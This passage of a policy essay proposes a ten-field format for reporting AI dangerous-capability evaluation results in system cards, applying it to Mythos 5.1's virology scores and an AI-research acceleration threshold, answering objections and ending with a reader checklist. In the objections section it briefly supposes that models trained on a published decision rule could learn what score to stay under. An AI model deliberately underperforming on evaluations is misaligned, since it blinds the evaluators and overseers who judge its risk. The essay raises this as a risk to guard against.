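Readers can still misinterpret fixed wording, as they have with terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" for one below a third. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what such terms meant in sentences from the panel's reports. Readers' answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they could look the definitions up, and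 were generally closer to 50%. A 2014 study in 24 countries, led by Budescu, found the same tendency. In both studies, readers' answers were closer to the definitions when the numerical range appeared next to the term in the sentence.

Companies should therefore print the meaning with the word each time, as in "undecided (this result could have come from a model above the threshold or from one below it)", and not only in a glossary at the back of the system card. They should also test the three words on readers, because some people will probably take "undecided" to mean "probably fine".

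### The virology results, rewritten

The Mythos 5.1 card describes the two virology scores as "exceeding the 0.80 benchmark on both tasks", which readers can easily mistake for crossing CB-1.

Here is the same result with the ten fields. "Not given" means the value is not in the card's text. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for details of these tests, so some values may be in those cards, but an entry should repeat them.

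| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Mythos 5.1 can design the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus. This is one part of CB-1, which also requires that the model significantly help people with basic training to make and use a weapon. |
| Decision rule | Above 0.80 on each task is a warning sign. No score on these tasks can show that the model has crossed CB-1. Score that would help rule CB-1 out: **not given**. Date of the rule: **not given**. |
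| Comparisons | People with basic training, with and without the model: **not given**. Experts: **not given**. Earlier models: **not given**. |
| Effect | 0.81 and 0.87. Intervals: **not given**. Number of attempts: **not given**. |
| Elicitation | An earlier helpful-only version produced "several scores" on the CB-1 tests. Whether it produced these two: **not given**. Tools and token limit: **not given**. |
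| Distance | The model designs a process, and nobody carries it out. How often designs with such scores would work: **not given**. |
| Conclusion | Warning line: both scores above it. CB-1: undecided. Action: CB-1 safeguards stay in place. |
| What would have changed it | **Not given**. |
| Who decided | Names or roles: **not given**. Disagreements: **not given**. |
| Expiry | **Not given**. |

The missing intervals matter most for the score of 0.81. If Anthropic had run the first task ten times and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 (both numbers are invented), the 95% interval would be about 0.77 to 0.85, and it would be unclear whether the model's true average was above even the warning line. With the same assumptions, the interval around 0.87 would be about 0.83 to 0.91, which is clearly above that line.

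For the executive summary, Anthropic could shorten the entry to three sentences: "Mythos 5.1 scored above our warning line on two virology design tasks. These tasks cannot show whether it has crossed CB-1, and our evidence as a whole leaves that undecided. We apply the CB-1 safeguards as a precaution."

Anthropic says in its executive summary that it believes the model has CB-1 capabilities. It could therefore write "shown" if it named its evidence, but these two scores would not be enough.

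### "Not yet by a factor of 2", rewritten

Anthropic used this phrase without disclosing that its private estimate was just under two. The entry below uses information public by early December 2026. "No public value" marks what Anthropic redacted or has not published.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anthropic's models are improving at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of AI. |
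| Decision rule | An observed or expected doubling crosses the threshold. How to treat a range that includes two: **no public value**. |
| Comparison | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The rate that Anthropic used: **no public value**. |
| Effect | Just under two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Range: **no public value**, but Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. |
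| Measurement record (in place of elicitation) | Benchmark scores and internal indicators. Most of the leading indicators: **no public value**. |
| Distance | The indicators lag, so Anthropic would have difficulty measuring a very recent speedup. |
| Conclusion | Observed doubling: undecided. Expected doubling: **no public value** for July. |
| What would have changed it | **No public value**. |
| Who decided | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. Disagreements: **no public value**. |
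| Expiry | Describes the position on 15 July 2026. Date for a new estimate: **no public value**. |

In one sentence, this becomes "We estimate that the pace of progress is just under twice what it was, but it may have doubled, so we cannot say whether we have crossed our threshold."

METR's published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't belong in the blank left for the range. It comes from one benchmark index and includes later models, so it describes a different estimate. Anthropic could add it as a new entry with its own date, and that entry would also be undecided.

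Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and "undecided" alone leaves that out. The climate studies suggest adding a number, for example "undecided, with about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two" (again an invented value). Readers could then tell this case from one where the company had no idea.

A company may dislike reporting "undecided" because it invites the question of whether its protections are ready. Mowshowitz recounts that, for this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and complete, AI-analysed logs of its critical AI development work, and that it was not close to finishing all of this. A verdict of "not yet" makes the work look less urgent, but it also reduces trust. When Anthropic judged in November that its next model did not meet the threshold either, Mowshowitz (2026) titled his discussion in *Fable and Mythos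 5.2* "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

The expiry date matters even more for a claim about the pace of improvement than for a test score. In the September card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's jump in ability appeared to be "a one-time event" and not a lasting acceleration. Nine weeks later, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. METR handled its own ageing evidence well in the Mythos 5.2 card, published on 9 November, where it dated its contribution to 23 September and told readers to consult its newer assessment for a broader picture.

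### Objections

**It would take too much work.** Anthropic published one system card on 9 June 2026 and another on 30 June. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out ten weeks after the 5.1 models were released. Staff already working to deadlines would have to fill in ten more fields for every test. Reuel and colleagues warn that forms evaluators must complete by hand duplicate work and have not been widely adopted in the past. They also found that when a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat it.

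However, about half of the fields stay the same from one release to the next, so a company has to write them only once per test. These are the claim, the decision rule, the human comparisons, the distance from the real task and the result that would change the company's mind. Software can copy the version, the limits and the number of attempts from the test's logs. Weaker models also need less new reporting. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, the subject of the 30 June card, did not advance its capability frontier, so the card could have referred readers to the entries for a stronger model and explained why they applied.

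Reporting more fields also leads to more mistakes. Two days after publishing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures labelled with the wrong model configuration and a result reported with the wrong effort setting. It listed the changes and their date at the front of the card, which is an easy and adequate remedy.

**Companies would game this format**, and the right-hand column of the first table lists ways to do so. A company could also run twenty tests, register a rule for each and publish only the five that turned out well. To prevent this, companies would have to register the list of tests along with the rules. No format stops outright fraud. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

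A company can also change the rule. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or a competitor will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a release is waiting. Registering the rule doesn't prevent such a change, but it lets readers see the old rule, the new one and when it changed, and ask for the result to be judged under both.

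**The numbers would look more exact than they are.** A 40% chance based on five people's hunches differs from a 40% success rate in a trial, and printing both in the same format could mislead readers. The company should state where each number came from and print the individual estimates if there are only a few. Using vague words instead would be no more honest, though. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low", and later in the same report it revised its February rating in the same way. Mowshowitz points out that these terms appear to have no strict definitions. A reader can't tell how much the risk rose or how wrong the February rating was.

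**Publishing some fields would help attackers.** In those fields, the company can write "withheld", give the reason, and name the outside body that has seen the contents. If only one field is dangerous, the company should still fill in the other nine. Future models may also be trained on a published decision rule and could learn what score to stay under. A company worried about this can leave the rule with an outside evaluator and publish it after testing.

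The most serious objection to a reporting form is that the most important judgements don't fit in its fields. MCNAIR's outside review of the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 pointed out how much Anthropic depends on evaluations that need people. In Anthropic's verdict on AI research, the "most significant factor" was its staff's everyday experience of using the model. An experienced biologist may distrust a plan before being able to explain why, and a form that accepts only scores would exclude the best evidence.

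The fields can hold part of such a judgement. The company can report how many people used the model, for how long and on what work, what they saw it fail at, and which of them disagreed with the verdict. It can also ask them in advance what would change their minds. The rest needs prose after the entry, and the company should say when its decision rested on that prose rather than on a score, so that readers know they are being asked to trust someone's experience.

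### A checklist for a card without these fields

Until companies adopt something like this, a reader can ask eight questions of any result.

1. **Which line did the model cross?** If it is a line on one test, don't report that the model crossed a policy threshold.
2. **When did the company draw the line?** If there is no date, allow for the possibility that it came after the score.
3. **Who or what is the comparison?** Without people who lacked the model, the result doesn't measure uplift.
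4. **How close is the result to the line?** If it is close and there is no interval, call it undecided.
5. **Which version took the test, and how hard did the testers try?** If the card doesn't say, a low score shows only what the model can do at least.
6. **What did the model or the participants physically do?** Put that in the first sentence, for example "on a written test".
7. **Could a dangerous model and a harmless one both have produced this result?** If so, the company has neither shown the danger nor ruled it out, whatever safeguards it chose.
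8. **What date does the result describe, and has a newer model come out since?** Give the date and the model's name whenever you repeat the result.
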